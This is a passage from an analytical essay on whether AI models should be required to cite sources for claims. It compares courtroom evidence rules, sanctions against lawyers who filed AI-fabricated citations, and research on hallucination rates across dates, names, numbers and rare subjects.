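The Rules of Evidence govern what a jury, or a judge sitting without one, may hear at trial. They do not apply to everyday speech, so a resident of Orrevik can tell a neighbour what the footbridge cost without producing the council's accounts.

Courts have reasons for strictness that don't apply to most conversations. Jurors aren't allowed to look up the bridge on their phones, and their verdict can ruin someone. A chatbot's reader can usually search further or leave the question open. Even in court, the rules of evidence don't always apply. A judge deciding whether evidence is admissible need not follow them, except those on privilege, and they don't apply to grand juries or at sentencing.

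Courts also rely on the opposing side to enforce these rules. If nobody objects to hearsay, the jury usually hears it. When a chatbot tells someone that Askernes took a bribe, she isn't there to object, which makes the claim more dangerous than it would be in court, where her lawyer would object for her.

Courts generally prefer a live witness's memory to a written account, whereas a source requirement makes a model rely on a written account rather than its own memory. The courts' reason is also the basis of an argument for holding models to a stricter standard than people.

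### The argument from cross-examination

A guest at the opening can testify to its date without a document because she was there and Askernes's lawyer can question her. The lawyer can ask where she was standing, whether she is thinking of a different ceremony, and whether the council is paying her. She also commits a crime if she lies under oath.

A model witnessed nothing, and asking it how it knows the date achieves little. Khalifa and colleagues pointed out that standard training does not link a fact to the document it came from. When asked for its grounds, a model can produce an explanation, but this is more generated text and may be no more reliable than the date. On this argument, a model should have to provide a document where a person could rely on memory.

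US law gives great weight to the chance to question whoever made a statement. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarises it, the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not tell the jury what an absent analyst reported for the prosecution, even to explain the expert's own opinion. The same principle supports a recent amendment to Rule 801, which makes it easier to use a witness's earlier inconsistent statements as proof because the witness is in court to answer questions about them. The amendment was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress intervened.

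Most human knowledge isn't eyewitness knowledge either. Someone who tells a friend that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 wasn't there, and she may not remember where she read it. If a lack of personal knowledge disqualifies the model, it disqualifies her too, so it is fairer to compare a model to a well-read person than to a witness.

Some difference remains, because the engineer's friend knows which subjects she is careful about and can hold a mistake against her. But even a well-read person would normally say how she knew about a bribe or where she found an exact quotation. The argument from cross-examination is strongest for claims like these, and gives little reason to demand a source for the cables or for the opening year of a bridge that appears in every encyclopedia.

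Lawyers disagree about whether an AI's output should count as hearsay. Under Rule 801, only a person can make a hearsay statement. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. He argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, although the officer generally couldn't repeat the same conclusion from a colleague. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI, so that courts excluded such statements unless an exception applied.

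The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule is probably the wrong tool for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But Bellin's proposal comes closer to a source requirement, because a court can often ask for the underlying document instead. If ChatGPT placed the defendant in a hotel based on the hotel's guest register, the prosecution can produce the register.

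### Can a reliable process stand in for a witness?

Courts accept evidence from instruments that nobody can cross-examine, such as thermometers and clocks. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces an accurate result. By this reasoning, a model with a good enough record of accuracy should not need a witness or a document to support its statements.

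Under the Advisory Committee's draft note on AI evidence, a court assessing such a record would consider whether the training data was representative and whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. It would also consider whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output. On this last point, a model can be easier to test than a person, because a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times in slightly different words and count the answers, which a lawyer can't do with a witness.

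The requirement of similar circumstances is hard to meet for a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a model correctly answers all 95 questions about famous bridges but only three of five about obscure ones. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but the relevant figure for the Orrevik footbridge is 60%. Five questions are far too few to establish that figure, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

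Even a well-established error rate describes only the process as a whole. If a model were right about bribery 99% of the time, a million such claims would include 10,000 wrong ones, and neither the reader nor Askernes could tell from the rate whether hers was one of them. A document lets them examine that claim. Reliability is a better substitute for a source when the reader can repeat the process, as when calculating 15% of the cost.

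### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 is the Advisory Committee's main attempt to apply this idea to AI. Rule 702, the test for expert evidence, already applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. It doesn't clearly apply when a party presents the AI's conclusion directly or through a witness who ran the system without knowing how it works, so a party might avoid the test by not calling an expert.

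In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a draft rule for comment. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would have been expert testimony. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The version that the committee revised in May 2026 refers to artificial intelligence instead and drops the exception for instruments. It spells out what the party offering the evidence must establish:

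- The evidence will help the jury or judge to decide the facts.
- It is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice, and the rule would not apply to facts that a judge could notice under Rule 201. According to the draft note, if nobody could explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party had not shown reliability. An expert might still overcome this by describing the system's training and pointing to validation studies that show a low error rate.

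The committee received 59 written comments on the published draft by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it, arguing that AI outputs often function like expert testimony. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

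The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the drafting, responded to a related worry that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. "The status quo already allows this," she wrote, in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about the law, but a rule that describes how to do without an expert could still prompt more people to try.

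Other critics objected to borrowing the language of Rule 702. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for a January hearing argued that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to apply it to algorithms. Capra answered that separate standards would subject an expert who used AI to two tests at once.

The Justice Department told the committee in May that the problem had not yet appeared in court, but Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between copying a phone's contents with software from Cellebrite and feeding those contents into an AI tool to infer who knew whom. In her view, the copy may not need an expert, but the inference should have to meet the tests for expert opinion.

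Owens's distinction also applies to a chatbot that has read the council's accounts. If it copies the cost of the bridge, a link to the right page is enough for the reader to check the figure. If it concludes from the pattern of payments that someone took a bribe, the accounts alone don't establish the claim, so the reader also needs to see the reasoning.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Its members preferred the revised version but thought it had changed enough to need a new round of public comment. They agreed unanimously to consult technology experts and practising lawyers before deciding whether to publish it. In its report for the 3 and 4 June meeting of its parent body, the Standing Committee, the committee recommended no action on the rule. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version was now more than three years from taking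 effect.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. On 16 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* reported that judges were still considering changes to the evidence rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft, and judges must apply the existing rules to AI conclusions.

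### Citations to cases that do not exist

Lawyers face a separate source requirement when they argue about the law. A brief is not evidence, but judges expect its statements of law to cite authorities that they can look up. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and similar rules in many state courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Courts can punish violations, so filings written with AI are a good example of how an enforced source requirement works.

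The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 for submitting fake research from ChatGPT. One of them had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine", according to *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court* (Shin, 2023). The practice continued despite the publicity, and in July 2026 Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* reported that sanctions against lawyers were mounting and called judges "AI firewalls".

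Penalties in 2026 ranged from compulsory training to five-figure sums. In January, a federal judge in Pennsylvania punished two lawyers over at least eight false citations, ordering one to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, according to *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Sawicki (2026) reported in *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors* that a California court awarded $25,000 in February for the work of responding to an error-ridden motion. The same month, a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. He called their violations the most egregious he had ever seen, according to *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (Mealey's, 2026).

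In May, a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, but did not fine her (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). A New York lawyer and his firm were sanctioned $10,500 for a brief with fabricated citations and inaccurate quotations (Loudon, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, 2026).

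Judges have generally treated the failure to check, rather than the use of AI, as the misconduct. They also hold lawyers responsible for work that others did. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly reports that a court fined a local counsel $1,000 for signing documents without checking their citations, even though he acknowledged his responsibility and expressed remorse. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers but spared their local colleague, who had received the brief at the last minute.

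How a lawyer behaves after the mistake comes to light also matters. In August 2026, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who understood how serious it was to file AI-written arguments without proper review. She contrasted him with a lawyer in another case who knew before filing that nobody could find the full text of a fake case and said nothing.

Some false citations name cases that don't exist, while others attribute quotations to real cases that don't contain them. In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) checked a sentence about delaying discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) that a petitioner had attributed to an earlier decision. The sentence wasn't in that decision, and the judge could not find it in any other case "in Delaware or elsewhere".

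In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a later case in the same court, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January 2026 that they had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs filed a corrected brief the next day, which removed the quotation marks from erroneous statements but kept the statements. Their lawyer then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

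In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) noted, for example, that the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people entrusted with running an organisation almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. On 1 July, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

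Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he used. The court gave its final ruling on 13 November 2026. It ordered him to pay $2,500 for failing to verify the brief and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

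*Leiske* shows that replacing a quotation with a paraphrase works only if there is a source for the gist. The lawyer had none. If a model has invented Askernes's remark about the railings, writing that she regretted only the railings is just as false, and harder to catch without quotation marks.

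## Should numbers, dates and other specific details require a source?

A rule requiring a source for every number, date and name would be easy to apply, because software can find most of them in a sentence. In the answer about the Orrevik footbridge, the rule would cover the opening date and the cost but not the claim about the cables. Its usefulness depends on how often models get such details wrong and how many false claims contain none.

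### Facts that nothing else implies

A model can learn how suspension bridges work from descriptions of many bridges, because the same explanation fits them all. But those descriptions don't imply that the Orrevik footbridge opened on 9 May 2009. It can give that date from memory only if the date was in its training data and the model memorised it.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, a model that has learned to compare numbers can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never seen the two together. The publication year of *The Shining* is arbitrary because no rule gives it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses that year as an example of a fact that a model has to learn by repetition.

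A model that predicts text well can still get arbitrary facts wrong, and its skill at prediction can even cause the errors. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that makes up whole sentences of this kind, each with a name, a place and a day, will produce plausible statements that are mostly false.

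### The once-seen-facts result

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model trained only to predict text must get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text has ten statements about when a bridge opened. Seven are about the Brooklyn Bridge, and the other three are each about a different obscure bridge. Three of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so Turing's estimate is that about 30% of further statements would be about a bridge missing from the sample. This is because deleting one of the ten at random would have a 30% chance of losing a fact altogether. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method becomes accurate in large samples.

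The model imitates its training text, so it too will write about unfamiliar bridges around 30% of the time. It has no dates to recall for these bridges, and far more dates are wrong than right, so nearly every date it writes for them is false. This argument holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance.

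Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and answers, including the answer "I don't know". Suppose that the training text contains N questions with their answers. Let s be the share of the N whose question appears only once and has a real answer. Let W be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is then at least

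> s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives the answers it assigns a probability above 1/W with how often those answers appear in the training text. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

If 20 million of 100 million questions about birthdays appear only once, s is 20%. The second term takes off 0.5 percentage points and the third takes off 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20.1% in this case, so the minimum is close to what is achievable. With only 10,000 questions, the third term alone would be 90 points, and the formula would give no minimum above zero.

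The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear only once in its training data, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. The share of such birthdays matters only as an estimate of how many birthdays are missing from the data.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask the model each question as often as it occurs in training. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The proof also treats the right answer as a random choice that nothing else helps to predict, which may make the result too pessimistic. A council, for example, is more likely to open a footbridge in May than in January. Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker assumption. *Innovation* (2026) explains that it lets the chance that an unseen statement is true differ from the average by up to a fixed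 factor.

The result sets a minimum, and models can do worse. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published paper's title usually appears in many places, such as its author's CV and several indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still invent them, as the tests of 26 models on biomedical references showed. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

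### What later training and search change

The result applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers train them further before release, which can teach them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, because it would output "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

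*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can make far fewer false statements by declining to answer more often, without knowing any more. The test has 1,000 difficult questions with short answers, such as how many games a basketball player appeared in during one season. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. Each was right on about 54% of those it attempted, so GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 44% of all the questions and Claude Opus 4 to 16%. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, because both models date from 2025 and the researchers deliberately kept questions that models found hard.

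Search made a much bigger difference, and models that could use tools had nearly perfect scores. This is a strong argument for requiring a source for arbitrary details, because looking things up helps most with these claims. A model can't work out the footbridge's opening date by reasoning, but it may need only one page to find it.

Even with the right document, a model can get a detail wrong. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout a false date, 2013, for the Battle of White Mountain and told it to keep every value exactly as given. It wrote 1620, the true year. Its memory was right here, but the same habit would introduce an error if the document were right and the memory wrong. A model may also cite the right dataset but give the wrong figure. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model putting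 the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure was 5.7%.

### Error rates by type of detail

Few studies separate error rates by type of detail. The clearest breakdown is by Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, who turned facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" Without any documents to consult, GPT-4o gave wrong answers in English at these rates:

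| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| People and organisations | 31.7% |
| Quantities, such as measurements | 16.5% |
| Places | 12.8% |

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and there seem to be no comparable error rates for models released in 2026. The newer models probably make fewer errors of every type, but it isn't clear whether the types still rank in the same order.

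The best evidence on more recent models is less direct. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about subjects picked at random from Wikipedia, then had another model compare the statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. The pages contradicted 11.5% of the statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 24.2%. The contradicted statements were most often about what kind of thing the subject was or where it was, followed by dates of birth and death, countries, nationalities and the people who made a film. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970. The ranking is based on counts rather than error rates, so a type of statement can top the list just because models make it so often.

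Some kinds of references are more likely to be false than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the authorities that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o had cited in 189 exam answers, and judged 66.9% of the precedents false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. The once-seen-facts result suggests a reason, since lawyers cite the same articles of a code repeatedly, while many court decisions get little attention. o3's overall rate of false citations was 30.8% when it was given only example answers, and 22.8% when it was also given the text of relevant laws.

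Conversations about dates and numbers also contain hallucinations unusually often. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 exchanges between people and chatbots, of which 31.4% contained a hallucination. The rate was 60% for exchanges about dates and calendars, and the same for mathematical problems. But many such questions require the model to work out an answer, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models remember dates.

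The evidence supports treating dates and names as risky. It is weaker for numbers in general, since GPT-4o got quantities wrong only about half as often as dates.

### Popular and rare subjects

The once-seen-facts result implies that models should do worse on subjects that people seldom write about. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* with 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, ranked by how many people had viewed their Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about popular subjects, such as the Rio Grande, but only 50% to 63% of its claims about rare ones, such as the Pequonnock River. Part of this gap may come from the method, because articles on rare subjects tend to be short and a true claim counts against the model if Wikipedia omits it.

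Giordano and Razniewski found a smaller effect. Web pages confirmed 79% of what GPT-5.4 stated about the most popular 5% of subjects and 76% of what it stated about the least popular 62%. The difference in coverage was larger. GPT-5.4 stated 39% of the known facts about the popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, the confirmed share fell from 63% to 51%. The study's prompt allowed short lists for obscure subjects and an empty list for unknown ones, which may have encouraged GPT-5.4 to state less.

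No model tested consistently refrained from making claims about things that do not exist. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 such things, including the "Gulf of Varennes", GPT-5.4 generated statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

A model that is wrong about a rare subject may also have little chance of correcting itself. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that small models had answered wrongly with great confidence, and measured how highly the models had ranked the first piece of the true answer. In Mistral-7B, the median rank was 6 for common facts and 42 for rare ones. Asking such a model to reconsider is unlikely to bring up an answer ranked so low.

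Rarity doesn't fully explain why models invent details. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often a model invented a code for it. The study measured frequency in hospital discharge summaries, so a concept that is common there could still have a code that is rare in training text. Even so, a source requirement for codes shouldn't exempt common diseases.

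### Does detail make a false claim more convincing?

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more likely to be true. "The footbridge opened on 9 May 2009" is false whenever "the footbridge opened in 2009" is false, and also if the footbridge opened on any other day that year. But people often find the detailed version more convincing. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people take a precise estimate as a sign of confidence. *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (Bell and Loftus, 1989) found that even trivial details could make a witness more persuasive to mock jurors.

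Precision is often a good sign that a person's answer is correct. Someone who gives the exact day a bridge opened has probably looked it up or was there, because most people who don't know will say "about fifteen years ago". A model can produce an exact date as easily as a vague one, so precision is a much poorer sign that its answer is correct.

Claude invented a figure, 27%, in its summary of the poetry paper. Illingworth thinks that such a figure "makes a sentence feel checked". Claude also gave the paper's date as 2019 instead of 2018, an error that few readers would notice.

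Many wrong details resemble the correct ones, which makes them hard to spot. Shen and colleagues found that 34% of wrong answers came from confusing related people or things with similar names, and 28% gave the wrong date, such as the date of death instead of birth. Another 24% had the right unit but the wrong value.

However, a detail also makes a claim easier to check. A reader can search the poetry paper for "27" and see that the figure isn't there. If the summary had claimed only that poetry improves memory, it would have been just as false, but the reader would have had to read much more of the paper to find out. If only numbers required a source, a model could avoid the requirement by deleting the number and keeping the false claim.

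### Computed figures

Requiring a source for every number would be too broad, because it would cover arithmetic. One of Haas and colleagues' questions asks for the age gap between the artist George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which is 30 years. A model should have a source for the two dates of birth but doesn't need one for the subtraction. Similarly, it needs a source for the footbridge's cost but not for 15% of that cost.

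Models make mistakes when they work out an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A citation would not have helped with this error. A model should show its working for any calculation that the reader can't do at a glance, so that a reader who doubts the result can repeat it.

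### Famous dates and constants

Albert Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as the footbridge's opening date, because a reader can't deduce either from other facts. But the birthday appears very often in the training text, and according to Kalai and colleagues, large models seldom make mistakes about facts mentioned this often. The common-knowledge exemption can therefore cover the birthday at little risk.

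The exemption should cover only facts that any general reference work would confirm, such as the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge in 1883. A date should not be exempt just because an encyclopedia includes it. Wikipedia gives Robbie Ryan's year of birth, and at least one model still got it wrong.

The same goes for physical constants. Few readers could work out that light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second in a vacuum, but they can check it in any physics textbook. The strength of the steel in the footbridge's cables is also a physical quantity, but the model would need the manufacturer's data or a similar source to state it.

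An AI should cite a source for a figure that only specialists know, even if every specialist knows it, though a principle they all accept may not need one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of AI answers about European guidelines for treating heart disease. Of the 59 errors that experts confirmed, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds, such as the point at which a treatment becomes advisable. These counts don't show how often the AI answers got thresholds wrong, and cardiology guidelines contain many thresholds. But a wrong threshold can harm a patient, who is unlikely to know the right one.

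### Round numbers

Rounding a number changes the claim being made. Haas and colleagues asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which their source gave as 2,111,578. One model gave the exact number as 2,111,532. The researchers' revised grading accepts this answer, which is off by 46, because it allows a margin of about 5% for very large quantities. It allows about 1% for most medium-sized quantities and none for small counts. These margins are reasonable for testing what a model remembers, but the answer was still false as a statement of the exact number, whereas "about 2.1 million" would have been true.

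Rounding therefore makes a model more likely to be right but gives the reader less information. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) measured this trade-off on two sets of factual questions. But a rounded figure still needs a source. A model can't deduce "about four million crowns" any more than it can deduce 4.2 million, and if it has confused the footbridge with another bridge, the rounded figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

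An estimate is different if the model shows the reader how it derived it. Suppose the model assumes a footbridge is 60 metres long, takes a typical cost per metre from a cited handbook, and multiplies them. The reader can then question the assumed length or the handbook. The model should also make clear that the result is an estimate of what such a bridge would cost, not a report of what the council paid.

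### Facts that change

Some facts that were common knowledge when the model was trained have since become false. Prices, heads of government, company directors and the footbridge's weight limit all change. Giordano and Razniewski had 100 of their Wikipedia subjects sorted by how likely the knowledge about them was to change. Of these, 46% were classed as never changing, such as historical events and people who have died, 29% as unlikely to change, and 25%, mostly younger public figures, as likely to change.

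When a fact can change, frequent mentions in the training text don't make a model's answer reliable, and they can make errors more likely. If a prime minister held office for ten years and a successor took over a month before training ended, the training text will mention the old prime minister far more often. A model could then be confident and wrong about a widely known fact.

A source can also be out of date. Shen and colleagues tested a system that looked up answers in a copy of Wikipedia and Wikidata from November 2025. Of the errors that remained, 31% were on questions for which that copy was too old. A source for a fact that changes therefore needs a date, and the model should include it in its answer. For example, "the weight limit was three tonnes in March 2026" stays true even if the council lowers the limit in April.

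This suggests that the common-knowledge exemption should cover who was US president in 1990, but not who is president today, however well known that is. A model with a search tool can check in seconds, and one without it can at least state when its knowledge ends.

### False claims without any detail

A more serious weakness of requiring sources only for specific details is that many harmful claims contain no number, date or name. Examples include "This medicine is safe during pregnancy" and the principle that the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* wrongly drew from a real case.

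Illingworth describes two studies of AI summaries that overstate research findings. In one, which covered 4,900 summaries, most of the ten models tested stated conclusions more broadly than the scientific texts did. For 100 medical articles, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, although the Claude models stayed close to the originals. The other study, of six models and 100 articles, examined summaries that overstate causal claims and found that adding safeguards to the prompt can reduce the problem.

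Changing one word can make a claim wrong. In the audit of answers about heart disease, 14 of the 59 confirmed errors concerned the logic or strength of a recommendation. If a guideline says that doctors "may consider" a treatment and the model writes that they "should" give it, a check that looks only for numbers will miss the error.

Models may even invent general descriptions more readily than details. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested two small models with questions about terms, people and places that do not exist. When asked what something meant, Mistral 7B invented an answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% when asked for a date. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 13.8% and 1.4%. A name often suggests what an unknown thing could be, so it may be more obvious that the answer is missing when the question asks for a date.

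*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers to journalistic questions about supplied documents, and suggests that existing lists of error types may not capture them well. A rule that requires sources only for numbers, dates and names would probably miss some of them too.

### Could the reader have worked it out?

A better trigger is whether the reader could work the claim out. If a claim follows from common knowledge, or from facts for which the answer already gives a source, it needs no source of its own. If it doesn't follow, the model should have a source unless the claim is itself common knowledge and unlikely to have changed. The two triggers compare like this:

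| Claim | Contains a detail? | Can the reader work it out? | Source needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen per cent of the cost is 630,000 crowns | Yes | Yes, from the cost | Only for the cost |
| The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 | Yes | No | No, common knowledge |
| The footbridge opened on 9 May 2009 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The footbridge's weight limit is three tonnes | Yes | No | Yes, with a date |
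| Poetry improves memory | No | No | Yes |
| A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables | No | No | No, common knowledge |

Whether a detail needs a source must depend on whether a reader could work it out, not on how easily the model can guess it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, which studies relations such as the one between a landmark and its country, or a company and its chief executive. For some relations, a single mathematical rule approximately converts a model's internal representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. This works well for countries and constellations, but less well for chief executives.

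The researchers then asked four small models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The better a relation fitted the pattern, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One model placed the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The correlation also held in two larger models, though a correlation across 15 relations doesn't establish the cause. Answers about real subjects were also more accurate for relations that fitted the pattern better. The pattern thus seems to help models answer when they have some information about the subject, but to mislead them otherwise.

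A model that says an unknown building is in the United States because many buildings are there is guessing, since nothing about this building implies that it is there. A claim should count as inferable only if the model can give steps that lead to that answer and rule out the others. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may need stricter checks of the evidence before giving an answer that fits such a pattern.

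This trigger requires more sources than a rule about details would, because it is close to the old Reuters rule of sourcing every statement except established facts. It is also harder to apply. A program can find a number in a sentence, but deciding whether a claim follows from another takes judgement, and two careful people may disagree.

Specific details are still a useful warning sign. A developer could have software flag every number, date and name, and the model could then check whether each one is common knowledge or follows from something already sourced. But the model should also check claims about causes, safety and what the law requires, which the software would not flag. For example, it would need a source for the claim that poetry boosts memory, whether or not the claim included a figure such as 27%.

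## Should every claim about a named person or organisation require a source?

Software can find names in a sentence as easily as numbers, but a false claim about a named person can also harm that person. If a model gives the wrong opening date for the Orrevik footbridge, it misleads the person who asked. If it falsely states that Tove Askernes took a bribe, it also harms Askernes, who hasn't seen the answer and can't correct it.

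An AI should be careful with claims about people, but it doesn't need a source for every sentence with a name in it. "Askernes designed the footbridge" is a plain fact about her. "Askernes would change nothing but the railings" attributes a view to her, and "Askernes took a bribe" accuses her of a crime.

### Facts, attributions and accusations

For plain facts, the main test is whether the reader could work the claim out, and a name adds little to it. The model needs a source to say who designed the footbridge, because no reader could deduce it and no general reference work would confirm it. It needs none to state that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. The name matters mainly when it is unclear whether a fact is common knowledge. For example, the claim "Askernes retired in 2015" could lose her commissions if she is still working. In doubtful cases about living people, the model should cite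 a source.

The case is stronger for attributed words and views. What Askernes said about the railings is an arbitrary fact, like the opening date, but her remark also carries her authority as the engineer, so a reader may rely on it when judging whether the bridge is safe. If the model invented the remark, it has used her reputation to support a claim she never made, and other people may hold her to that claim.

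Accusations most need a source, because false accusations do the most damage. "The engineer of the Orrevik footbridge took a bribe" accuses a particular woman without naming her, so the requirement should apply whenever readers could identify the person. Software that checks only for names would miss this sentence. Changing it to "someone on the design team took a bribe" doesn't help much if the team had three members.

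### The Seigenthaler hoax and Wikipedia's policy

Wikipedia adopted its strictest sourcing rule after a false accusation. On 26 May 2005, an anonymous editor created an article about John Seigenthaler, a journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. The article said people had briefly thought Seigenthaler was directly involved in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and added, "Nothing was ever proven."

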